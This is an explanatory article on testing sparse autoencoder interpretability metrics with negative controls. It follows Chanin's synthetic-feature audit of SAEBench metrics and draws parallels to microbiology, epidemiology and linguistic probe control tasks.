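# Negative controls for sparse autoencoder metrics: testing a metric on features the autoencoder does not track

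## Sparse autoencoders, proxy metrics and negative controls

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, hope that each direction stands for something a person could name, such as French text or a profession. But nobody has a list of the directions a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's directions against it. Instead they use proxy metrics, which are scores they can compute and hope will correlate with the quality they can't observe.

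A negative control tests the metric itself by running its usual procedure on a feature for which the SAE has no unit. A sound metric should give a poor score in this case, so a good score suggests the metric is unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, applied this test to two commonly used metrics and tried to apply it to a third. The direct evidence on how SAE metrics behave under the test comes from that one audit.

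### Features as directions

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, and revises the list layer by layer. The list at a given layer is an activation vector, x. In Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, it has 2,304 entries, so each token is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, think of the features of the input as directions in that space. On this picture an activation is a sum:

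x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + … + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is how strongly that feature fires on this token, and b is a constant offset. Most of the cᵢ are usually zero, because any one piece of text involves very few of the concepts a model represents.

A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for at most 2,304 directions at right angles to one another. A model that represents more features than that has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses colour as a small example, with three features in two dimensions. The overlap can distort readings of the features. If red, green and blue are 120 degrees apart in a plane and red is active alone with strength 1, the reading along the green direction is cos 120° = −0.5. A decoder that sets negative values to zero then gives the right answer for green. When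 red and green are both active with strength 1, their readings each drop to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

This works as long as few features fire at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same tradeoff in trained toy networks, where a nonlinear decoder suppresses the rare and small interference when features are sparse, but in doing so shrinks the values it keeps.

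It is less certain how much of this applies to real language models. Elhage and colleagues worked with very small networks and wrote that it was unclear what to generalize from them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some features with a clear meaning have a more complicated shape than a single direction. SAE research mostly treats features as single directions anyway. The negative control makes the same assumption, since it only works if a feature is one definite thing that an SAE either has or lacks.

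### The autoencoder

An SAE gets only the sums, the activation vectors, and from these it has to work out the directions. It does so in two steps, which Chanin writes as follows:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which maps the activation x to a longer vector z, whose entries are the latents. For each latent, the encoder takes the dot product of x with that latent's row of the matrix W_enc, adds a bias, and applies σ, a function that sets small or negative values to zero. The latent fires if the result is nonzero. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a column in W_dec, which is a direction in the model's activation space. The decoder scales each direction by how strongly its latent fired, then adds them together with an offset b_dec to get x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of x.

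A latent therefore has an encoder half, which determines when it fires, and a decoder half, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. A latent can fire at the right moments but add the wrong direction, and a metric computed only from z will not detect the error.

Training a basic SAE minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the total size of the latents, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few latents. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on one input. One of the published SAEs for Gemma-2-2b that Chanin tested has 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 125, so on a typical token more than 99% of its latents are zero.

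The researcher chooses the number of latents, the SAE's width, before training, and this number caps how many features the SAE can hold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) state in *SynthSAEBench* that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the number of true features. Nobody knows that number, but there is good reason to believe the claim. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, could list all the London boroughs when asked, but researchers could find features for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million latents.

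A simple model of error gives the usual account of which features get latents. Suppose that a feature adds 1 unit of error each time it fires if it has no latent of its own, and a smaller amount s if it has one. Giving a latent to a feature that fires with probability p then reduces the average error by p(1 − s). This reduction grows with p, so N latents reduce error the most when they go to the N most frequent features, which leaves rarer features without latents. The argument assumes that every feature adds the same amount of error and is one clean direction. It can fail when a feature has a complicated shape, because that feature may take up many latents, each of which reduces the error a little more.

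A feature is tracked if the SAE has a latent for it and untracked otherwise. On a language model, this distinction is unclear. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that latents split as SAEs get wider, which is a difficulty for the early conjecture that a wide enough SAE would arrive at the model's "true features". One latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) became three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. It is hard to say whether the smaller SAE tracked the digits feature, so a control that depends on the answer is unreliable.

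### Judging an SAE without the answers

Chanin uses the quality of an SAE to mean the degree to which its latent directions line up with semantically meaningful features. Nobody can compute that for a language model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) wrote, "We don't know how to measure how good an SAE is," when they launched the beta version of SAEBench, which has since become the standard suite of SAE evaluations.

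The obvious substitute is the training objective, which measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations at a given L0. Most work on new designs has competed on this. In the paper that followed the beta, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) give a reason to distrust it. An SAE of infinite width with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and still offer no insight into the model. It could keep a separate latent for each activation.

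SAEBench addresses this problem by using eight metrics, which it applies to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested subsets of the latents must each reconstruct the activation on their own, did slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction but best on five of the eight metrics, so someone choosing a design by reconstruction alone would have rejected them.

The three metrics that matter for the control all use probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained to detect a concept.

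- Sparse probing measures whether a concept sits in a handful of latents, by testing how accurately a probe can detect it from only k of them.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether each class in a group, such as four professions, has latents of its own, by removing one class's latents and comparing the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the others.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures whether an unwanted cue sits in a small removable set of latents, by taking a classifier that has learned to lean on the cue (gender, say, in place of profession), removing those latents, and checking how far its accuracy recovers.

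According to Chanin, progress on SAE architectures comes from comparing small changes, such as a different sparsity penalty, activation function or auxiliary loss. Researchers judge each change by these proxy scores, and later work builds on the variant that wins. The small gains add up if the proxies rank SAEs correctly, but if the ranking is wrong, researchers work on changes that only look better and drop real improvements without noticing.

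The margins are small enough to make this a practical concern. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three random seeds, and computed 34 scores. Only seven of the scores separated the variants by clearly more than chance would explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On both TPP and SCR, at a standard setting that removes ten latents, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

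That problem is noise, which more seeds will reduce. A metric that measures the wrong thing is worse, because averaging can't fix it. Chanin points out that an arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would pass every test of noise and of the ability to tell SAEs apart. Detecting this failure requires a case where the right answer is known in advance.

### The negative control

Microbiologists use negative controls to detect contamination. To find out which bacteria live in a sample, a microbiologist extracts the DNA, copies it and sequences it. But chemicals, kits and room air carry bacterial DNA too, so a careful microbiologist also puts an unused sterile swab through the same protocol. The swab should yield no bacterial DNA, and any it does yield must come from somewhere other than a patient.

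Blanks of this kind often give a nonzero result. *Optimizing methods and dodging pitfalls in microbiome research* pools 11 sequencing experiments, in which real samples averaged 137,243 reads and the blanks averaged 6,613, or about 5% of that. A blank can also give no signal. In *Environmental DNA concentrations are correlated with regional biomass of Atlantic cod*, a study of cod DNA in seawater, researchers carried ultrapure water aboard ship alongside the ocean samples and detected no cod DNA in it.

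A negative control runs the ordinary procedure under a condition where the thing of interest is absent, so the result should be null. Any departure from null has some other cause, which may also be distorting the real measurements. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025) complain in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* that usage of the term varies between fields, but the logic is largely the same.

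*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a guide for epidemiologists, gives two conditions for a valid control in the framework most used for detecting bias. The effect under study must be absent from the control, and the control must be open to the same biases as the real measurement. The sterile swab meets the second condition because it goes through the same kit and machine as the real samples. A swab that skipped the extraction step would come out cleaner but could not reveal contamination from the kit.

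In a negative control for an SAE metric, the metric takes the place of the sequencing protocol, and an untracked feature takes the place of the sterile swab. In an ordinary sparse-probing task, the researcher tests whether a probe can tell from a few latents that a tracked feature is firing. In the control task, the researcher runs the same test on an untracked feature, with the same kind of data and the same probe. Chanin's rule is that if a metric scores highly on a feature that the SAE is not explicitly tracking, "something has gone awry". He also applies a version of this rule across many SAEs, where scores on untracked features should not rise as the SAEs get better.

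The rule needs conditions because an untracked feature is not like a blank sample. Ultrapure water contains no cod DNA, but an untracked feature is present in the activation every time it fires, and only the latent is missing. If the feature tends to fire together with a tracked feature, the tracked feature's latent will contain some information about it, and a valid metric may detect that information. Chanin found signs of this when he reran sparse probing on data whose features fired more often. A clean control isn't conclusive either, since two errors can cancel. *Negative controls*, a 2023 epidemiology paper, warns that the tool may lack both specificity and sensitivity, meaning it can raise false alarms and miss real faults.

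David Chanin, of Decode Research, the MATS research programme and University College London, released the audit in May 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning's website lists him as its only author. He also co-wrote SAEBench, the suite under audit, with fourteen others, and built SynthSAEBench, the synthetic testbed on which the controls run, with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. He therefore knows the code and had no obvious motive to criticise SAEBench unfairly. But the same person helped create the metrics and the data used as ground truth, and also judged the metrics. He has published the study's code and SAEs, so others can check the work.

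To run the control, a researcher has to pick a feature that the SAE doesn't track, and nobody can list those features for a language model. Chanin therefore used synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, and trained SAEs with room for only a quarter of them.

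## A synthetic model in which the untracked features are known

The synthetic activations come from SynthSAEBench-16k, a fixed list of feature directions with rules for when each one fires. A researcher can look up exactly which features were active in any sample, and how strongly. The features are identified only by number and don't stand for anything such as French or a profession, because SynthSAEBench-16k uses no language model or text.

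### Generating an activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with 16,384 random feature directions of length 1 in a space of 768 dimensions, and adjusted them to reduce their overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable because there are 21 times as many directions as dimensions. They measure overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. On average, a direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

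For each sample, the program draws a number gᵢ for every feature from a normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Feature i becomes a candidate to fire if

gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the feature's firing probability, and the right-hand side is the point on the bell curve that a draw exceeds with that probability. A feature with a firing probability of 5% has a threshold of 1.64. The draws for different features are slightly correlated because each depends partly on 25 random numbers that all the features share. With the published settings, the correlation between two features' draws typically has a magnitude of about 0.05 and is positive for some pairs and negative for others. Chanin describes the features at the top of the hierarchy and those outside it as firing independently, which is approximately true.

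Each candidate then gets a strength:

cᵢ = max(0, μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ)

The mean strength μᵢ falls steadily from 5.0 for the first feature to 4.0 for the last. The term εᵢ is another normal draw, and the spread σᵢ varies between features but is usually below 1. Next, the program cancels some candidates under the rules of a hierarchy. Finally, it multiplies each surviving feature's direction by its strength and adds the products and a constant offset. The result has 34 active features on average and the same form as the sum for a language model's activation.

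The synthetic model's settings are partly guesswork. Its activations have about the same length as those of Pythia-160m, a small language model with the same number of dimensions. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no real values to match when choosing the number of features or how strongly the features correlate.

### The hierarchy and the boundary

Many concepts are nested. Every poodle is a dog, for example, and every dog is an animal. The synthetic model imitates this with 128 trees of features. Each tree has one feature at the top, four below it, 16 below those and 64 at the lowest level. A child can fire only when its parent fires, and only one of a parent's four children can fire in the same sample. If several are candidates, the program keeps one at random. It then scales that child's strength by how strongly the parent fired.

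The trees contain 128 + 512 + 2,048 + 8,192 = 10,880 features. (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give 10,884, but Chanin's audit also gives 10,880.) The remaining 5,504 features are not in any tree.

The program numbers the features level by level, starting from the tops of the trees, and assigns lower firing rates as the numbers rise. The rates follow a Zipfian curve, a kind of power law, with an exponent of 0.5 and limits of 0.4 and 0.0005. If the rescaling to those limits is linear, the rate of feature i, counting from 1, is

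pᵢ = 0.0005 + 0.3995 × (i^(−0.5) − 1/128) / (1 − 1/128)

These are base rates, and the hierarchy makes many features fire less often. For example, four siblings at the boundary between tracked and untracked features each have a base rate of 0.36%, and together they would fire on 1.46% of samples. But they can fire only when their parent does, and only one at a time, and the parent's base rate is 1.01%. The program raises the children's probabilities to compensate, but their combined rate still can't exceed the parent's. Calculating the rates from the top of the tree down gives each sibling an actual rate of about 0.12%.

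The same calculation, which ignores the small correlations, gives 34 active features per sample, 25 of them among the first 4,096. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the same figures in the benchmark's documentation, so the calculated rates below should be close to the real ones.

| Part of the model | Features | Calculated firing rate | Tracked | Untracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a tree | 128 | 40% to 3.3% | 128 | 0 |
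| Second level | 512 | 3.5% to 0.8% | 512 | 0 |
| Third level | 2,048 | 0.9% to 0.2% | 2,048 | 0 |
| Lowest level | 8,192 | 0.22% to 0.04% | 1,408 | 6,784 |
| Outside any tree | 5,504 | 0.12% to 0.05% | 0 | 5,504 |

The last two columns follow from the width of the SAEs. Each SAE has 4,096 latents, so Chanin treats the first 4,096 features as tracked and the other 12,288 as untracked. The top three levels take up 2,688 of the tracked features, which leaves 1,408 for the lowest level. If the numbering goes through the trees in the same order at every level, those 1,408 features make up the lowest level of exactly 22 trees. Those 22 trees are then fully tracked, and the other 106 are tracked except for their lowest level.

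So every untracked feature inside a tree has a tracked parent that fires whenever it does, and the SAE's latents can carry information about the untracked feature through that parent. The features outside the trees have no parent and in that respect are closer to a blank sample.

### Scoring an SAE against the true features

Because the true directions are known, a researcher can measure an SAE's quality directly. The audit uses two scores for this. Mean Correlation Coefficient, or GT-MCC (GT is for ground truth), compares directions. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The score is the average similarity of the pairs:

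GT-MCC = (1/4,096) × Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

The sum runs over the matched pairs, wⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j scaled to length 1, and dᵢ is the direction of the feature paired with latent j.

GT-F1 measures how well each latent's firing matches the activity of the feature whose direction is closest to the latent's decoder direction. Each firing of the latent counts as a prediction that this feature is active. Precision P is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is active, and recall R is the share of the feature's firings that occur when the latent also fires. The latent's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and GT-F1 is the average over all latents.

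Suppose there are three orthogonal features, A, B and C, and an SAE with two latents. The first latent's decoder direction is A, and the second's is 0.8B + 0.6C. The best pairing matches the latents to A and B, so GT-MCC is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. Suppose also that each feature fires in 100 of 1,000 samples and no two fire together. The first latent fires exactly when A does, so its F1 is 1. The second fires whenever B or C does, so as a detector of B it has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. GT-F1 is the mean of the two F1 scores, 0.83.

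Feature C is untracked in this example, but the second latent fires every time C does. C activates that latent less strongly than B does, so a higher threshold could stop it from firing for C. That would raise GT-F1 to 1 and leave GT-MCC at 0.9, because GT-MCC does not depend on when latents fire.

The two scores don't always change together in trained SAEs either. In BatchTopK SAEs, reducing L0 from 25 to 20 raised GT-F1 from 0.73 to 0.82, while GT-MCC stayed at about 0.75. Chanin therefore counts a proxy metric as successful if it tracks either score.

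Neither score depends on which features an SAE has learned. An SAE with perfect latents for the 4,096 rarest features would score 1 on both, even though it might have a latent for every feature that Chanin treats as untracked in a control.

### The panel of SAEs

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations, each on 200 million samples. There was one SAE for each of five designs at each L0 target of 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45.

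- Standard SAEs use a penalty on the total size of the latents.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep only the largest latents across a batch of samples, so the number per sample can vary around a set average.
- Matryoshka SAEs do the same, and their smaller nested subsets are the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the direction that best fits what is left of the activation and subtracting it.

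The first three Matryoshka sizes equal the numbers of features in the top three levels of the trees. This may give the Matryoshka SAEs an advantage here that would not carry over to a language model.

Chanin also added three deliberately broken SAEs, all based on the JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 25. The first has random weights. The second also has random weights, but its threshold keeps its L0 near 25, so sparsity alone can't distinguish it from a real SAE. The third has the original encoder but a shuffled decoder, so each latent fires on the same inputs as before but adds a direction that belongs to another latent.

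The shuffled SAE gets exactly the same GT-MCC as the working one, because GT-MCC depends only on the set of directions, and shuffling changes only which latent has which direction. GT-F1 does fall, because a latent now fires at times that have little to do with the feature nearest its new direction.

The oracle SAE, which Chanin built by hand, is at the other extreme. Its decoder directions are the first 4,096 true directions. Its latents take the true strengths cᵢ directly from the generating program, whereas a trained encoder has to estimate them from the summed activation, with interference from every other active feature. The oracle scores 1 on both GT-MCC and GT-F1 by construction. It is also the only SAE in the panel for which the boundary between tracked and untracked features is certain, because it has a latent for each of the first 4,096 features and for no others.

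### Does a trained SAE learn the first 4,096 features?

Chanin assumes that the trained SAEs learn roughly the first 4,096 features, by feature number. He uses this cutoff for the whole panel without measuring it for each SAE.

The earlier argument that latents go to the most frequent features supports the assumption. That argument requires every feature to add about the same error when it fires. This is roughly true here, because the squared strength of a typical firing varies only from about 25 to 16, while firing rates vary by a factor of several hundred. Frequency should therefore decide which features get latents, and the first 4,096 features are the most frequent.

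But the argument is weak near the boundary, where frequencies hardly change. By the calculation above, the last tracked features fire on about 0.12% of samples, and so do the first features outside the trees, nearly 7,000 places further down the list. More than 2,000 untracked features fire at least 80% as often as the last tracked ones. Little in training favors one of these features over another, so chance probably determines which of them get latents.

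The trained SAEs also fall well short of perfect recovery, with a GT-MCC between 0.56 and 0.79. A latent with a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.15 with its closest feature, so the SAEs have clearly learned something. But GT-MCC is an average, and it doesn't show how similarity varies across latents. A GT-MCC of 0.75 could mean that every latent has a similarity of 0.75 with its feature, or that 71% of the latents match their features perfectly and the rest are no better than random. In the second case, about 1,200 supposedly tracked features have no latent.

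The hierarchy makes low similarity harder to interpret. SAEs are prone to feature absorption, in which the latent for a specific feature also represents a more general feature, in place of the general feature's own latent. Suppose a latent fires exactly when one lowest-level feature does, but its decoder adds that feature and its three ancestors in equal amounts. If the four directions are at right angles, the latent has a similarity of only 0.5 with each. Most people would still say that the SAE tracks the lowest-level feature, since the latent detects it perfectly.

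Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ordinary linear probes to detect each of the first 4,096 features and got an average F1 of 0.97, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. So the problem isn't that the features are hard to read from the activations.

They also report uniqueness, which is the number of different features that are closest to some latent, divided by the number of latents. The documentation gives these averages for SAEs with an L0 of 25, over five training runs per design:

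| Design | GT-MCC | GT-F1 | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.793 | 0.879 | 0.999 |
| BatchTopK | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.984 |
| JumpReLU | 0.753 | 0.732 | 0.989 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.693 | 0.446 | 0.828 |
| Standard | 0.604 | 0.556 | 0.898 |

A uniqueness near 1 is only weak evidence that an SAE has a latent for each of 4,096 features, because random latents also score high. If 4,096 latents had random directions, they would be closest to about 3,620 different features, for a uniqueness of 0.88. The Standard SAEs are barely above this. The Matching Pursuit SAEs are below it at 0.828, which means their latents are closest to only about 3,390 different features, so at least 700 of the supposedly tracked features are not the closest feature to any latent. The other three designs do much better than random, but uniqueness doesn't measure whether the features closest to their latents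 are among the first 4,096.

Latents that never fire, known as dead latents, further reduce the number of tracked features. The Standard and Matching Pursuit SAEs had essentially none. BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs had more at an L0 of 15, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the drop in Matryoshka's scores to them, though these latents turned out to fire very rarely. About 200 JumpReLU latents died with the default training settings, and changing the latents' starting threshold and size prevented most of them from dying.

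Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't break recovery down by firing frequency, so none of these measurements is a direct answer to the question. The answer may also depend on the synthetic model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on a different synthetic model, three of four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

Still, the error in the boundary is limited. An SAE with 4,096 latents can have separate latents for at most 4,096 features. Even if all of those were features that Chanin calls untracked, two thirds of the 12,288 untracked features would have no latent. In the less extreme case above, where 1,200 tracked features have no latent, about 10% of the untracked features would have one if all the spare latents went to them. An average over many randomly chosen control features should therefore be fairly safe, but a single control task could easily use a feature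 that the SAE does track.

### Checking a single feature

A researcher with the synthetic model can check any feature directly instead of relying on its number. For feature i, the check needs two values:

best cosine = the largest |wⱼ · dᵢ| over all latents j

best F1 = the highest F1 of any latent j as a detector of feature i

The best cosine measures whether the decoder contains the direction. Among 4,096 random directions, the best would have a cosine of about 0.14, so a value near that means the direction is missing. The best F1 measures whether any latent fires at the right times, even if its direction doesn't match. It would identify the absorbing latent described above, which detects its feature perfectly but has a cosine of only 0.5.

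A feature is tracked if the same latent gives it high values on both measures, and untracked if both values are low. What counts as low depends on the hierarchy, because a parent's latent can partly detect its children. When a third-level feature fires, each of its four children is active up to a quarter of the time. As a detector of one child, the parent's latent would have a recall of 1 and a precision of up to 0.25, so an untracked child can have a best F1 of 0.4. A feature outside the trees has no parent, so its best F1 should be much closer to zero.

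The check takes little compute. The cosines require one matrix multiplication. The F1 values require enough samples for rare features to fire, and a feature that fires on 0.05% of samples fires about 500 times in a million. The program generates around 300,000 samples per second on one H100, a graphics processor common in AI research. Trained SAEs for this synthetic model are public, so anyone could plot the cosines and F1 values against feature number.

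A sharp drop at 4,096 would support Chanin's boundary. If the values declined gradually, a better control would leave out features near the boundary and use, for each SAE, only features that it clearly doesn't track.

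## What a control score says about a metric

A control task ends in a number. Suppose that a probe detects an untracked feature with 90% accuracy. Chanin's rule treats a score like this as a sign that the metric is at fault, and the reasoning behind the rule has four steps:

1. A metric's score on a feature should reflect how well the SAE represents that feature.
2. An SAE with no latent for a feature does not represent it.
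3. The metric should therefore give the feature its floor, the score that means there is nothing to find.
4. If the score is higher, something else raised it, and the same thing may raise scores on ordinary tasks.

Each step is open to objection. A defender of sparse probing could say that the score, read literally, measures how much k latents reveal about a concept, not whether the autoencoder represents that concept. If a latent for dogs helps the probe pick out poodles, then the latents contain information about poodles, and a high score is correct.

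This is a fair description of the procedure, but researchers use the score to support the stronger claim that the concept is located in those few latents. If few of the negative examples contain dogs, the dog latent detects poodles almost perfectly. A researcher who concludes that it is a poodle latent, and removes it to make the model ignore poodles, will make it ignore every other dog too. The accuracy figure was right, but it didn't support the conclusion. TPP is harder to defend, because its purpose is to measure whether each class has latents of its own.

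An SAE can also represent something without having a latent dedicated to it. It might have one latent for French and another for legal text, but none for French legal text. A probe on both latents would detect French legal text well, and most people would say the SAE represents it. This is less of a problem in the synthetic model, where no feature is simply a combination of others.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on a task with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but the floor for TPP is less obvious. TPP chooses which latents to remove by how much their removal damages one class's probe. If that probe has learned anything, those latents will tend to matter more to it than to the other classes' probes, so TPP may score above zero even on a control task.

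Finally, whatever raised the control score may not distort scores on ordinary tasks. If an SAE has a good latent for dogs, a probe for dogs will use it, and faint traces of dogs in other latents add nothing. The traces matter when the SAE has a poor latent for the concept or none, because it can then get a good score without tracking the concept well. Researchers studying a language model don't know beforehand whether the SAE has a good latent for a concept, and they run the metric partly to find out.

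### Controls in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have studied in more detail what a control result implies about the main result. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) popularized negative controls in their field with *Negative Controls: A Tool for Detecting Confounding and Bias in Observational Studies*. A negative control outcome is one that the exposure under study, such as a vaccine, can't affect. A negative control exposure is one that can't affect the outcome under study.

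One of their examples is the influenza vaccine. Healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated, which would make the vaccine look protective even if it did nothing. Deaths outside the influenza season are a negative control outcome because general health affects them but the vaccine can hardly prevent them.

*Influenza vaccination in patients with end-stage renal disease*, a systematic review, includes a study by McGrath of patients with kidney failure. After adjustment for known differences, vaccinated patients had 29% lower odds of dying during flu season than unvaccinated patients (an odds ratio of 0.71). Outside the season, when the vaccine can't explain the difference, their odds were 55% lower (0.45). The review rates the study at high risk of bias, citing results of this kind. A study by Bond found a similar odds ratio in season, 0.73, but 0.90 outside it. The 95% confidence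 interval for the second ratio, 0.77 to 1.10, is compatible with no bias and also with a fair amount of bias.

Off-season deaths meet both conditions for a valid control because they share the bias of the main comparison but not its causal path. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which only 4.3% of the papers explained why the control should share the bias.

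Correcting the main result for the bias found in the control can mislead. Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn in *Negative controls* (2023) that the two biases may differ in size or even direction. For example, dividing McGrath's 0.71 by 0.45 gives about 1.6, which would mean that the vaccine raised the odds of death by more than half. That is hard to believe, and the bias was probably stronger outside the season than in it. For the same reason, a researcher can't simply subtract an SAE's control score from its ordinary score and treat the remainder as genuine.

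In an SAE control, the SAE corresponds to the exposure and the metric's score on a feature to the outcome. The score on an untracked feature is therefore a negative control outcome. An SAE with random weights is closer to a negative control exposure.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold also separate two inferences. If the control must show nothing whenever the main analysis is sound, then a control that does show something is evidence that the main analysis is unsound. A researcher who wants to conclude that the main analysis is sound because the control shows nothing needs the reverse to hold, that the main analysis must be sound whenever the control shows nothing.

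Under the right conditions, a sound SAE metric would plausibly give a clean control, but passing the control does not show that the metric is sound. A metric that returned 50% for every feature and every SAE would pass every negative control while measuring nothing. To rule this out, a researcher also needs a positive control, where the right answer is known to be high. The oracle SAE provides one on tracked features.

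### Control tasks for probes

The closest precedent in machine learning comes from research on probes. A probe may detect nouns and verbs in a model's activations because the activations encode parts of speech, or because the probe memorized which words are usually nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorizing.

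Hewitt and Liang took activations from ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

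| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as accurate on random tags, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. This low selectivity isn't evidence that ELMo lacks that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise interprets low selectivity only as a sign that researchers can't tell what the probe relied on. Similarly, a bad control score for an SAE metric casts doubt on the metric but doesn't show whether the SAE is any good.

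Controls can also change a ranking, which matters for metrics used to rank SAEs. With a linear probe, accuracy was higher on the first layer of ELMo than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which may explain its small lead in accuracy.

Their method doesn't require a control score at chance level. The linear probe, which they prefer, still gets 71.2% on random tags, far above chance. In principle, a probe could correctly tag every word it saw in training. Selectivity compares two scores, whereas Chanin's rule requires a judgment about whether one score is too high.

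Later work questioned whether the control score depends only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't encode random labels. Activations that encode which word they came from contain most of what the control task needs. SAEs have the same problem, since a tracked parent's latent can contain much of what a probe needs to detect an untracked child.

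*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe that ignores context and memorizes each word's tag does best. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This penalizes a probe for needing a lot of data or a complicated rule.

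An untracked feature avoids the objection about unlike tasks, because it is a real feature of the activations and differs from a tracked one mainly in lacking a latent. It can also expose information leaking between latents, which only a control with a real feature can do. Random labels test for memorization, and a sparse probe on 16 latents, with 16 weights and a constant, has far too few parameters to memorize a thousand of them. Sparse probing would therefore pass a random-label control almost regardless of how much information leaks.

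*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of reasoning models, matched its controls to specific faults. It used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state (the activations at one point of a model's written reasoning) would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well by learning only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well the probe recovers position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the probe can tell those states apart. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

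### Level and correlation

Chanin's rule concerns the level of the control score, but his main table reports how that score correlates with SAE quality, and he expects no correlation. A metric can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

The correlation is Spearman's ρ, which depends only on order. The researcher ranks the SAEs by quality, ranks them again by control score, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

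Here dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of SAE i, and n is the number of SAEs. The result is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The following table uses invented scores for two metrics on a control task with a floor of 50%.

| SAE | Quality (GT-MCC) | Control accuracy, metric A | Control accuracy, metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
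| 1 | 0.60 | 92% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 89% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 91% | 50.3% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 93% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 90% | 50.5% |
| **ρ with quality** | | **0** | **1** |

Metric A gives every SAE a score of about 90% for a feature that none of them tracks. It fails the level test badly, but its correlation with quality is exactly zero. Metric B passes the level test because its control scores stay close to the floor, yet those scores rank the SAEs perfectly by quality.

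Which failure matters depends on how the metric is used. Metric A is a poor choice for finding out whether a particular SAE has a latent for a concept, because a score of 90% is almost no evidence that it does. It may still work for comparing SAE designs, as long as the spurious part of the score is about the same for every SAE. Metric B has the opposite problem in principle, because the spurious part of its score is larger for better SAEs. But the effect is only 0.4 percentage points, which is harmless if scores on ordinary tasks differ by 20 points. ρ doesn't reflect this because it doesn't measure the size of differences.

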